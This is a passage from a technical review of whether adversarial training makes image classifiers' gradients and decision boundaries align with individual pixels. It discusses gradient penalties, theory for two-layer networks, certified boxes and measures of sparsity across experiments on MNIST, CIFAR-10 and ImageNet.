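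On MNIST, √d is 28, so an l∞ budget of 0.3 allows an l2 distance of up to 8.4. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) gives this factor of √d as one reason why a different regulariser, also based on a local approximation of the network, did worse against l∞ attacks. The regulariser matched PGD training at small l2 budgets but fell behind at every l∞ budget tested, by 35 percentage points at ε = 0.15.

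Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the error of the linear approximation. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 and searched perturbations within that limit for the largest gap between the true loss and the linear prediction. The gap was around 10 when training used one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 when it used four or more. Guessing uniformly among ten classes, by comparison, gives a loss of 2.3. With too few steps, the loss surface became so irregular that following the gradient no longer led to the worst perturbations. The penalty therefore describes training with a strong attack reasonably well, partly because such training makes the loss more linear.

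Training with the penalty instead of adversarial examples also tests the approximation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a transformer on unaltered ImageNet images with an l1 gradient penalty and compared it with one trained on three-step PGD attacks at ε = 4/255.

| Attack size | Accuracy with gradient penalty | Accuracy with PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| 1/255 | 72.0% | 72.5% |
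| 2/255 | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% |

The gap grew with attack size but stayed below ten percentage points up to 32/255. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) also found gradient penalties competitive with adversarial training.

The result depended on the network's activation function. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a ReLU network, its clean accuracy fell sharply and its robustness barely improved. After they replaced the ReLUs with smooth functions, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. The failure with ReLUs may come more from optimising the penalty than from the approximation itself, because a ReLU network's gradient doesn't change smoothly with the image or the weights.

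### Why the penalty may not produce sparse gradients

An l1 penalty on the weights of a linear classifier can set each weight to zero separately. A network's gradient entries are not independent in this way, because each is a sum of contributions from many hidden units, and the same units contribute to the entries for other pixels and other images. Making one entry exactly zero at one image would usually change many others. This may be why Lunk and colleagues found that most entries were close to zero but very few were exactly zero.

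Experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues raise a more serious doubt. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with l1 and l2 gradient penalties, single-step l∞ and l2 attacks, and PGD. All the methods gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, and the l1 and l2 penalties were nearly interchangeable once rescaled. Across the networks, the average l1 norm of the gradient was almost exactly proportional to the average l2 norm, with the same slope for every training method.

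That slope is directly relevant to alignment. A gradient's l1 norm is about 55 times its l2 norm when all 3,072 entries are equal, and the two norms are equal when only one entry is non-zero. Concentrating the gradients should therefore have lowered the ratio, so a constant ratio suggests that l∞ training shrank them without making them more concentrated. However, averages over many images could hide some concentration, and the attacks used to measure vulnerability were small, at 0.5% of the pixel range compared with about 3% in most work on CIFAR-10. Lunk and colleagues later found more concentrated gradients under l∞ training in their own CIFAR-10 networks.

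### A theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk and colleagues offer the most direct mathematical argument that l∞ training favours sparse gradients in networks. Their theorem concerns two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = b₀ + Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- the average loss on the n clean training examples
- the average harmful change, meaning the furthest that an attack of size ε can push f(x) towards the wrong label
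- weight decay, λ × ½ Σ (aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖₂²), which penalises large weights.

Weight decay ensures that a best network exists. Without it, the loss might keep falling as the weights grow without limit, and the sequence of trained networks might not converge.

The theorem applies as the dataset size n and the network size m grow and the budget ε shrinks to zero. ε must shrink more slowly than (ln n)^1.5/√n and 1/√m, and the ratio λ/ε must approach a positive constant α. One valid choice is m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3). ε has a lower limit because the average loss on n examples has a random error of roughly 1/√n. If ε were smaller than this error, chance differences between training sets would outweigh the effect of the attack. Xie and Huo found a similar threshold at 1/√n in the linear case.

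Under these conditions, some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function that achieves the lowest possible average loss on the whole population. Among all such functions, it minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data + α × Barron norm of f

The average gradient norm is a form of total variation, which measures how much a function rises and falls. A function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 has a total variation of 2, however steep the slopes are. For a classifier with two inputs whose output jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, total variation is the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data. The attack determines how to measure that length, because the gradient norm is the dual of the attack's norm.

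The Barron norm of a function is the smallest weight-decay penalty among two-layer networks, of any width, that compute it. A hidden unit with output weight a and input weights w adds ½(a² + ‖w‖₂²) to the penalty. Doubling w and the unit's bias while halving a leaves the function unchanged, and the penalty under such rescaling is smallest when |a| and ‖w‖₂ are equal, where it is |a|‖w‖₂. The Barron norm therefore sums |a|‖w‖₂ over the hidden units, and it is higher for functions with many sharp bends. Unlike the l1 norm, it stays the same when the function is rotated relative to the pixel axes.

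For a linear function with weights w, the two terms become ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. Gradient descent minimises the same kind of combination when training a linear classifier under l∞ attack.

### What the theorem leaves open

In the limit, the gradient penalty only breaks ties between classifiers that are equally good on clean data. A pixel that helps even slightly therefore keeps its influence if all the best classifiers use it. In linear training with a fixed ε, by contrast, soft-thresholding removes any feature weaker than ε, even though this lowers accuracy.

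Cross-entropy, the loss that nearly all image classifiers use, is strictly convex in the network's output. The theorem also assumes that data can occur anywhere in the input region, so only one function can achieve the lowest loss, and the networks converge to it whether the attack is l∞ or l2. With the absolute error |f(x) − y|, several functions can achieve the lowest loss, but they can differ only where the two classes are equally likely. Photographs leave most of pixel space empty, so they may allow many equally good classifiers, but the theorem's assumption about the data excludes this case.

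The theorem's objective also differs from that of standard adversarial training for most losses. The two agree for the absolute error with outputs between 0 and 1, where a fall of 0.2 in f on an example of class 1 raises the loss by exactly 0.2. With cross-entropy, however, a harmful change of 1 on an example with a margin of 5 raises the loss by only 0.011, while the theorem's objective still adds 1. The theorem's objective therefore penalises the gradients of confidently classified images much more heavily. Lunk and colleagues expect that a version for standard adversarial training would penalise the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of f, which would match the first-order approximation.

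The limit may also be far from practical training. With ε = n^(−1/3), one quantity that must vanish is (ln n)^1.5/n^(1/6). It equals 5.9 for 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and is still about 1.5 for a trillion. Such bounds are often pessimistic, but this one guarantees nothing for datasets of ordinary size. The theorem also assumes that training finds a network very close to the best possible one, which gradient descent may not do. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, because deeper feedforward networks have no known equivalent of the Barron norm.

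### A test with two inputs

Lunk and colleagues also trained networks on a dataset where the best classifier is not unique. Each input is a point in a square with coordinates between −1 and 1. Both labels are equally likely in a smaller central square with sides of length 1. Label 1 has a probability of 90% to the right of the central square and below it, and 10% to the left of the square and above it. A good boundary must therefore run between the lower-left and upper-right corners of the central square, but the data don't determine its path.

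The networks had 2,000 hidden units and were trained on 1,000 examples, with ε = 0.24. Standard training produced a highly irregular boundary that followed noise in the labels. Under l∞ attacks, both standard adversarial training and the theorem's objective produced simpler boundaries with sections parallel to the axes. Under l2 attacks, the boundaries were much shorter and simpler than the one from standard training, but they had no axis-parallel sections and were roughly diagonal in the central square.

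Total variation explains the l2 result well, because the diagonal is the shortest path between the two corners, with a length of √2 (about 1.41), while a path parallel to the axes has a length of 2. Total variation doesn't explain the l∞ result. When the gradient is measured in the l1 norm, the length of a boundary is the horizontal distance it covers plus the vertical distance, so the diagonal and every staircase that moves only right and up have the same length of 2. Something else must have broken the tie, such as the Barron norm, the fairly large budget or the training process. The class probabilities also jump at the edges of the regions, whereas the theorem assumes that they vary continuously. The experiment therefore supports the predicted difference between l∞ and l2 training more than it supports the theorem's explanation.

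These boundaries are staircases, so they depend on both inputs even though each axis-parallel section depends on only one.

### Neurons that line up with input axes

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, studied a dataset with ten inputs per example. In each example, one of the first five inputs, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five inputs therefore always equals the label.

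Shah and colleagues proved that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, standard training has a possible end point that behaves like this sum. At every example, the gradient of the resulting network has the same magnitude for all five informative inputs, even though four of them are zero in that example. In experiments, networks with standard training likewise spread their gradients equally over the five inputs, while networks trained against l∞ attacks with ε = 0.35 had gradients concentrated on the one input that carried the label.

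The sum fails under attack because the attacker can reduce the informative input from 1 to 0.65 and push the other four to −0.35, which makes the total −0.75 and reverses the decision. By symmetry, no other linear classifier can do better than equal weights, which fail once ε reaches 0.2. A network can do better by giving each input its own hidden unit with a threshold. If each unit ignores values smaller than 0.35, the attacker gains nothing from the four uninformative inputs, and the informative input still activates its unit.

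To see whether networks learn such units, Shah and colleagues adversarially trained a network with 50,000 hidden units on the ten-input data. They rescaled each unit's input weights to length 1 and recorded the largest entry, which ranges from about 0.32 when the weights are equal to 1 when the unit is perfectly aligned with an axis. The units closest to an axis had large output weights, so they strongly influenced the decision. Most biases were negative, which gives the units thresholds.

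Shah and colleagues could not derive the exact classifier that adversarial training approaches, but they conjectured its form for ε close to 0.5. The conjectured classifier has two units for each informative input, one for positive and one for negative values, each with a threshold of 1/3. They proved that its gradient is non-zero only for the input that carries the label.

The conjecture as stated can't be right for the ten-input data. With a threshold of 1/3, an attack with ε above 0.4 pushes the four uninformative inputs far enough past the threshold to outweigh the informative one. A threshold equal to ε would completely block the perturbations of the uninformative inputs and keep the classifier correct for any ε below 0.5. This correction keeps the basic idea of one thresholded unit per input.

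In the experiment, neurons align strongly with the input axes, but the robust network does not depend on fewer inputs overall. Standard and robust networks both use the five informative inputs and ignore the other five, although the robust network uses fewer of the informative inputs for each example. The design also makes it impossible to tell why the neurons align with the axes, because both the edges of the attacker's box and the signals in the data run along them.

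Another of their datasets suggests that a similar effect doesn't need an l∞ attack. Each image contained a handwritten digit and an uninformative pattern, one above the other in random order. The gradients of standard networks covered both halves of the image, but those of networks trained against l2 attacks covered only the digit. Adversarial training can thus remove irrelevant pixels from the gradient without the l1 penalty, though this result doesn't show how evenly the gradient is spread within the digit.

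### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, offer a theory in which neurons line up with the components that make up the data, whatever their directions in pixel space. They model each input as

x = Mz + noise

The columns of M are the components, which might be edges or textures in an image. They have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Each entry of z is the amount of one component present, and most entries are zero. The label depends on all the components about equally. If M is the identity matrix, each component is a single pixel. The ten-input dataset is a simple case of this.

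Allen-Zhu and Li proved that standard training of a two-layer ReLU network produces many neurons whose weights are close to one component of the data plus a small "dense mixture" of nearly all the others. The mixture forms because gradient descent keeps adding a little of every direction that correlates with the label. It has almost no effect on ordinary inputs, which contain only a few components each, but an attacker can change all the components slightly at once. With 10,000 components, a perturbation along the mixture has about 100 times the effect of an ordinary input of the same length, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The trained network is accurate on clean data but misclassifies nearly every input under a small attack.

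Adversarially training this network makes it robust while changing its weights very little overall. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the network keeps most of what it learned and loses the mixtures, a process they call feature purification. They don't prove exactly which weights result, because their theorem allows for weak attacks that might leave parts of the mixtures in place. With a good attack, the proven robustness implies that the mixtures no longer affect the output much. They also prove that neither linear classifiers nor low-degree polynomials can be robust on such data, even when they classify the clean inputs perfectly. As in the ten-input example, robustness requires units that can ignore small signals.

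Experiments on CIFAR-10 gave some support for the theory in deeper networks. Adversarial training raised one network's accuracy under l2 attack from 0% to more than 42%, while most neurons' weights stayed close to their original directions.

This theory and the gradient penalty make different predictions about pixels. The penalty favours concentration on pixels only under l∞ attacks. Feature purification occurs under both l2 and l∞ attacks, but it leads to pixel alignment only if the components themselves are pixels. If the components are waves that extend across the whole image, even a perfectly purified neuron responds to nearly every pixel, and removing the mixture need not make its weights sparser.

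The l∞ version of the theorem does depend on individual pixels, because it assumes that the absolute values in each row and column of M have a small sum. A component of length 1 spread evenly over 10,000 pixels has entries of 0.01, which add up to 100, so the assumption rules it out. The remaining components are concentrated on small groups of pixels, and neurons that align with them will be fairly sparse in pixel space because the data already are.

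## Measuring how far each pixel can move: certified boxes around images

The certified boxes of Liu and colleagues cover a whole region around an image, unlike a boundary normal. Each box has a separate half-width for each pixel. A pixel with a large half-width can move a long way without changing the decision, even while every other pixel moves within its own range.

### How the method builds a box

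The method looks for the half-widths ε₁ to ε_d that solve

maximise ε₁ × ε₂ × … × ε_d subject to F > 0 everywhere in the box

where F is again the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The product is proportional to the volume of the box. Checking the condition exactly is intractable for most networks, so the method uses a stricter condition that it can compute:

1. Give each pixel a range from xᵢ − εᵢ to xᵢ + εᵢ.
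2. Use these ranges to find a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the first hidden layer, then use those limits to bound the next layer, and continue up to the class scores.
3. Accept the box if the correct class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class.
4. Adjust the half-widths by gradient steps that increase the volume, with a penalty for violating step 3.
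5. At the end, shrink the whole box by 1% at a time until step 3 holds.

The method does step 2 in two ways and keeps the tighter limit for each unit. Suppose two ReLU units receive z = x₁ − x₂ and −z, where x₁ and x₂ are pixels, and the output is the sum of the two units. If both pixels start at the same value and can each move by up to 0.1 in either direction, z lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Only one unit can be active at a time, so the output is at most 0.2. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, so it adds the two maximums and gives a limit of 0.4.

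The other way is to enclose each ReLU between two parallel lines, here 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.1. When the two units are added, the z terms cancel and the limits are exactly 0 and 0.2. But for the first unit alone, the lines give a lower limit of −0.1 while interval arithmetic gives the correct value of 0, so neither way is always better.

### Boxes for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the worst point in a box lowers F by the sum of |wᵢ|εᵢ over all pixels, so the box is safe as long as this sum is no larger than F. In the largest box, every pixel uses an equal share of F. If one pixel used more than another, narrowing its side slightly and widening the other's would increase the volume at no cost. Each half-width is therefore

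εᵢ = F/(d|wᵢ|)

In the two-pixel example with F = 0.6 and weights (3, 0.1), the best box has half-widths of 0.1 and 3. The wide side belongs to the second pixel, which barely affects the classifier's output. A uniform box, with the same half-width for both pixels, reaches only 0.194, the l∞ distance to the boundary. For the diagonal boundary with weights (2.12, 2.12), the best box is uniform, with half-widths of 0.14.

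Liu and colleagues summarised each box by the geometric mean of its half-widths, which is √(0.1 × 3) = 0.548 in the first case. This is 2.83 times the uniform half-width. For any linear classifier, the ratio works out as

(arithmetic mean of the |wᵢ|) / (geometric mean of the |wᵢ|)

The ratio is 1 when all the weights have the same magnitude, and it grows as they become more uneven. Rescaling all the weights doesn't change it, so a smaller gradient alone enlarges both boxes but not the ratio. For comparison, a classifier with many weights drawn at random from a normal distribution has no special alignment with any pixel, and its ratio is about 1.51.

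### Box sizes in standard and robust networks

The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). All networks were fully connected, with three hidden layers. Adversarial training used 20 PGD steps and a budget of 0.1. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so this budget equals 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, much smaller than the 0.3 that is common for MNIST.

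| Dataset and units per layer | Training | Clean accuracy | Uniform half-width | Non-uniform half-width (geometric mean) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | Standard | 99.2% | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 |
| MNIST, 100 | PGD | 98.1% | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.43 |
| MNIST, 300 | Standard | 98.0% | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| MNIST, 300 | PGD | 98.9% | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| MNIST, 500 | Standard | 98.5% | 0.0319 | 0.0360 | 1.13 |
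| MNIST, 500 | PGD | 98.8% | 0.0436 | 0.1167 | 2.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,024 | Standard | 90.4% | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,024 | PGD | 88.4% | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, 1,024 | Standard | 84.3% | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN, 1,024 | PGD | 78.2% | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

The ratio was higher for the robust network in all five comparisons. On one randomly chosen MNIST image, some of the robust network's half-widths were as large as 0.4, four times the training budget. Liu and colleagues found similar long tails of large half-widths on the other datasets, which they take as evidence that the boundary is almost aligned with some pixel axes.

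They also infer from the same boxes that robust networks rely on fewer features, but they did not count the pixels a network needs or test the effect of removing the others. A half-width of 0.4 is only a fifth of the full pixel range, so the proof doesn't cover changing one of these pixels from black to white. The robust Fashion-MNIST network's ratio of 1.47 is also no higher than the random linear classifier's.

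### Loose bounds can hide wide sides

The network's decision is constant throughout a certified box, so the wide sides found in robust networks are real. A narrow side can mean either that the network is sensitive to that pixel or that the bounds are too loose to certify a wider range. This makes the comparison with standard networks less certain than the results for the robust networks themselves.

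The standard networks' ratios suggest that looseness matters. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the ratios are between 1.05 and 1.18, so the boxes are more even than those of a linear classifier with random weights. It would be surprising if the networks really depended on all pixels so equally.

Loose bounds could easily produce such even boxes. Suppose pixel 1 contributes 2 and 1 to F through two hidden units, and pixel 2 contributes 1.5 and −1.4 through the same units. If both units stay active, the true weights are 3 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic adds the absolute values and treats the weights as 3 and 2.9, so the certified half-widths are 0.1 and 0.103 instead of 0.1 and 3. The parallel-line bounds preserve the cancellation in this case, but they lose some of it when the box is wide enough to switch units on or off. Adversarial training could therefore raise the ratio by making a network easier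 to bound, without changing the direction of its boundary.

Step 3 adds more slack because it bounds each class score separately. A pixel that raises every score by the same amount can't change the decision, yet the method still makes the box narrow along that pixel.

*CTBENCH* (2024) describes propagation tightness, which is the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of the bounds that interval arithmetic gives. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports a tightness of 0.001 for a network trained with PGD at a budget of 2/255 and 0.007 at 8/255, so the interval bounds were roughly 1,000 and 140 times as wide as the best possible bounds. It also reports that PGD training barely affects tightness, which is some evidence against the idea that robust networks are much easier to bound. This result applies only to interval arithmetic, and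 the parallel-line bounds may behave differently.

Those bounds are also far from exact. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) tested several bounding methods on a convolutional MNIST network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3. The most successful was CROWN, of which the parallel-line method is a simplified version, and it certified only 11.9% of images at that ε. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had 89.3% accuracy under attack at the same ε. That accuracy is only an upper limit on true robustness, but the gap suggests that certified boxes often miss much of the safe region.

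Looser bounds probably also explain why the uniform boxes for the robust MNIST networks shrank from 0.0692 to 0.0436 as the layers grew from 100 to 500 units. Liu and colleagues note that bounds become looser in larger layers, and clean accuracy did not fall.

### The volume objective and the pixel range

Maximising volume favours uneven boxes. In the two-pixel example, widening pixel 2's side to 3 requires narrowing pixel 1's side from 0.194 to 0.1. Any pixel with an above-average weight gets a narrower side than in the uniform box. The same objective applies to standard and robust networks, so it can't create a difference between them by itself.

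It can exaggerate one, though. If pixel 2's weight falls from 0.1 to 0.001, its half-width grows from 3 to 300 and the ratio rises from 2.83 to about 27. The increase makes little practical difference if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The published algorithm doesn't limit the box to possible pixel values. If we cap pixel 2's half-width at 1, it uses only 0.1 of the score gap, which leaves 0.5 for pixel 1. The half-widths become 0.167 and 1, and the ratio falls to 2.11. The certified half-widths on the MNIST image were well below the full range, so such a cap would have changed little there. But a blank MNIST pixel already has the lowest possible value, so half of its side of the box covers values that no image can contain. Certifying the box for these values uses up part of the score gap.

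Blank pixels may account for much of the MNIST result. Removing a network's initial weights on pixels that never vary does not lower the standard training loss. PGD can change those pixels in every training image, so reducing their influence can lower the adversarial training loss. SVHN is a better test because its photographs have no blank margins, and the ratio still rose by a factor of 1.6 there. However, the labelled digit is in the centre of each photograph, so the edges may be mostly irrelevant.

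### Whether the same pixels are wide in every image

A network can use few inputs for each decision without using fewer overall, as in the ten-input example. Wide sides therefore show that a network depends on fewer pixels overall only if the same pixels have wide sides in every image.

Liu and colleagues compared box shapes by treating each box's half-widths as a vector and computing the cosine similarity between the vectors for pairs of images. The similarity is 1 when one box is a scaled copy of the other, and averages about 0.75 for random half-widths in 784 dimensions. For the MNIST networks with 300 units per layer, the mean similarity was 0.977 after standard training and 0.996 after adversarial training. The minimum rose from 0.504 to 0.910. On Fashion-MNIST the minimum also rose, but the mean fell from 0.981 to 0.975.

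High similarity alone is weak evidence of how many pixels a classifier uses. A linear classifier's boxes have the same shape for all images, whether it depends on one pixel or on all of them. Nearly uniform boxes also have a similarity close to 1. The results for the robust MNIST networks are more informative because the boxes are both uneven and similar, so the widest sides must belong to mostly the same pixels from image to image.

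In *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, Li, Ji and colleagues challenged the use of cosine similarity for comparing boxes, because large half-widths dominate it while the pixels that matter most to a decision have small ones. For example, boxes with half-widths (1, 1, 0.1, 0.02) and (1, 1, 0.02, 0.1) have a similarity of 0.997, even though their most sensitive pixels differ. They instead used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one set of widths into another.

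Their boxes also allow a pixel to move further in one direction than in the other. If a classifier's decision changes at 0.5 and the input is 0.3, a symmetric range can extend only from 0.1 to 0.5, while an asymmetric one can extend from 0 to 0.5. Li and colleagues computed such boxes for fully connected networks and for LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, again with a PGD budget of 0.1.

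By cosine similarity, adversarial training made the boxes more alike in seven of eight comparisons. The Wasserstein distance gave a different answer for the LeNets:

| LeNet trained on | Distance between boxes, standard | Distance between boxes, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.021 | 0.118 |
| SVHN | 0.041 | 0.071 |

For fully connected networks, adversarial training reduced the distance in four of five cases, which mostly agrees with the earlier result.

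In pictures of the boxes for the robust fully connected networks, the narrow sides formed an ellipse for every MNIST image and a coat shape for every Fashion-MNIST image, even when the image was a boot. These networks seem to have learned one fixed region that matters, and most of the pixels outside it are usually blank. In the robust LeNets, which are convolutional, the narrow sides followed the outline of each digit or boot. Convolutional networks are much closer to the models used on photographs, so the evidence that robust networks ignore the same pixels in every image comes from the less relevant architecture.

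Li and colleagues also checked whether narrow sides identify influential pixels. They ran an attack that looks for small l2 changes on a standard MNIST LeNet, first on all pixels and then only on those with narrow sides. The average number of changed pixels fell from 415 to 57, the total change fell from 28.8 to 19.5, and every attack still succeeded. Changing only pixels with narrow sides was therefore enough to change the decision, but this doesn't show that pixels with wide sides were irrelevant. The test did not include robust networks.

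### Certificates based on random noise

Randomized smoothing can certify larger networks because it doesn't need to bound each layer. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class. The more often the copies receive that class, the larger the region around the image in which the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to return it, with a small probability that the guarantee is wrong.

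Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, used this technique to certify ellipsoids with a different radius for each pixel. They maximised each ellipsoid's volume while trying to keep the best uniform ball inside it, which prevents one pixel from gaining room at another's expense. Their experiments included networks trained on noisy images and others trained with SmoothAdv, a form of adversarial training for smoothed classifiers.

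The ellipsoids did not gain more over the balls in the SmoothAdv networks than in the noise-trained ones, though they should have if adversarial training made boundaries more aligned. On CIFAR-10, the ellipsoids' average size, measured by the geometric mean of the radii, was 1.59 times that of the best ball for noise training and 1.56 times for SmoothAdv. On ImageNet, the ratios were 1.61 and 1.38.

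Part of this gain came from a better search, because the largest ball inside the ellipsoid was often bigger than the supposedly best ball. Dividing by that inner ball instead gives ratios of 1.22 and 1.29 on CIFAR-10, and 1.09 for both methods on ImageNet. Neither calculation shows a consistent effect. But SmoothAdv trains against l2 attacks, for which the two-pixel argument predicts no extra alignment, so this result doesn't contradict the findings for l∞ training.

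Smoothing certificates are also less direct evidence about the original network. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) adds a different amount of noise to each pixel, and the certified range for a pixel is proportional to its noise. With noise scales of 0.5 and 2 and a base radius of 0.4, one pixel can move by 0.2 and the other by 0.8, while the guaranteed uniform radius is 0.2. The wide range may partly reflect the noise, since heavy noise on a pixel hides its value from the classifier.

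### Testing the wide pixels directly

In a box, every pixel can move at once, so even an irrelevant pixel gets a limited range if the bounds are loose. A stronger test is to move only the supposedly unimportant pixels, all together. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes verification queries of this kind, in which the user chooses which pixels may move and how far. The verifier proves that the decision can't change, finds an input that changes it, or returns an inconclusive result.

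To test the alignment claim, the pixels with wide sides would be allowed to vary over their full range. An inconclusive result would point to loose bounds, whereas a narrow side in a box could result from either loose bounds or real sensitivity. Comparing the largest sets of pixels that can move freely in standard and robust networks would test the claim much more directly than comparing the volumes of their boxes.

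## Measuring how many pixels gradients and attributions depend on

Loose bounds can give a certified box sides of similar length even though the network is more sensitive to some pixels than to others. Gradients avoid this problem because backpropagation computes them exactly for a network of any size. However, they describe only small changes to one image. A CIFAR-10 gradient also has 3,072 entries, so comparing networks requires a single number for how uneven those entries are.

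### Three measures of sparsity

Thresholded sparsity is the share of a gradient's entries whose magnitudes are below a fixed cutoff. If a gradient has four entries with magnitudes 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, its thresholded sparsity at a cutoff of 0.05 is 0, because every magnitude is above the cutoff.

The Gini index depends on each entry's share of the total. If v₍₁₎ is the smallest of d magnitudes and v₍d₎ the largest, it equals

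1 − 2 Σ (v₍ₖ₎/‖v‖₁) × (d − k + 0.5)/d

From smallest to largest, the four entries make up 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15 of the total. The formula multiplies these shares by 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The products add up to 0.3083, and the Gini index is one minus twice this sum, or 0.383.

Hoyer sparsity depends on the ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm:

(√d − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂)/(√d − 1)

The l1 norm is 1.5 and the l2 norm is 0.922, so the ratio is 1.627 and the Hoyer sparsity is (2 − 1.627)/(2 − 1) = 0.373.

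| Magnitudes | Thresholded sparsity (cutoff 0.05) | Gini index | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0.383 | 0.373 |
| 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.383 | 0.373 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

The second row is the first divided by ten. This raises thresholded sparsity from 0 to 0.75, and dividing by twenty would raise it to 1, although the four pixels matter in the same proportions as before. The other two measures don't change. Thresholded sparsity can therefore make comparisons of robust and standard models seriously misleading, because adversarial training greatly shrinks gradients, by a factor of about a hundred in the ImageNet networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues.

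If k of the d entries are equal and the rest are zero, the Gini index is 1 − k/d, so equal reliance on 40% of the pixels would give a value of 0.6. If the entries are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the Gini index is about 0.41 and the Hoyer sparsity, for 3,072 entries, is about 0.21. It is therefore natural to call a gradient "almost aligned" only if it scores well above these values.

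### Gradients after l∞ and l2 training

Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18s, which are 18-layer convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 with a range of l∞ budgets and five random seeds. They also analysed existing ResNet-50s, larger networks of the same family, trained on ImageNet with different budgets. On both datasets, adversarial training lowered the l1 norm of the gradients and raised their thresholded sparsity, even with small budgets that barely affected clean accuracy. Shrinking gradients alone could explain both changes. But Hoyer sparsity also rose with the budget on both datasets, and shrinking can't explain that because Hoyer sparsity doesn't depend on scale.

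Lunk and colleagues also ran two control experiments on CIFAR-10. In the first, varying the strength of weight decay in standard training had very little effect on Hoyer sparsity. In the second, training against l2 attacks instead of l∞ attacks changed the networks' accuracy and the l1 norm of their gradients, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same and even decreased as the attack budget grew. The two-pixel argument predicts this difference between l∞ and l2 training, and a general tendency of robust networks to have cleaner gradients would not produce it.

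Lunk and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, using an l∞ budget of about 15/255. The average Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, and 0.20 after adversarial training. It was 0.22 with the objective they analyse in their theorem.

Both sparsity values are low. The standard network's Hoyer sparsity of 0.12 corresponds to an l1 norm 48.9 times the l2 norm, the same ratio as a gradient with about 2,390 equal entries out of 3,072 and zeros elsewhere. The robust network's sparsity of 0.20 corresponds to a ratio of 44.5, or about 1,980 equal entries. If an input were at the same l2 distance from both networks' boundaries, this difference would make its l∞ distance only about 10% larger for the robust network. Most of the robustness must therefore come from a smaller gradient relative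 to the score gap. The robust network's gradients are also no more uneven than random normal entries, and the standard network's gradients are more even than that. Adversarial training thus seems to have removed an unusual evenness without producing strong alignment with individual input features.

The modest size of the change may also explain a conflict with earlier work. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm was nearly the same for every training method on CIFAR-10, and Hoyer sparsity depends only on this ratio. A drop of only 9% in the ratio, as seen for frogs and ships, would be easy to miss when comparing averages across many networks.

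A gradient map usually shows the gradient of one class's score, whereas the boundary normal is the difference between the gradients of two scores. For example, the gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) each have a Hoyer sparsity of 1, but their difference has a Hoyer sparsity of 0.59. The difference can also be sparser than either gradient if the two share entries that cancel. Lunk and colleagues found that the gradients for two wrong classes, goldfish and tennis ball, on a photograph of a hummingbird were also sparser and more structured in the robust networks. This is encouraging but doesn't establish how sparse the normal is.

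### Whether smaller budgets give sparser gradients

Lunk and colleagues illustrate their argument with gradient maps of a single ImageNet photograph. They write in the caption that the maps converge to a sparse one as the budget decreases, but in their measurements larger budgets gave higher sparsity.

The caption seems to describe the theorem's limit instead of the experiments. In the theorem, the budget shrinks while the dataset and the network grow. The ImageNet networks were all trained on the same dataset. For a fixed dataset, a budget of zero is standard training, which produces dense gradients, so sparsity must either decline gradually as the budget approaches zero or drop suddenly at zero.

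A sudden drop is possible, because in linear regression with more features than examples, adversarial training with even a tiny budget selects the solution with the smallest l1 norm. Something similar might explain why small budgets made a difference in the image networks. But sparsity increased with ε among the budgets that Lunk and colleagues tested, so their measurements give no reason to expect the sparsest gradients from the smallest budgets.

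Looking at the maps is a poor way to judge how many pixels the gradients and attributions depend on. Lunk and colleagues draw each map by taking the largest magnitude across the three colour channels at each pixel, then rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1. A single extreme pixel can make all the others look dark, so two maps can look very different even when most of their entries are similar.

### Changing the norm of the attack

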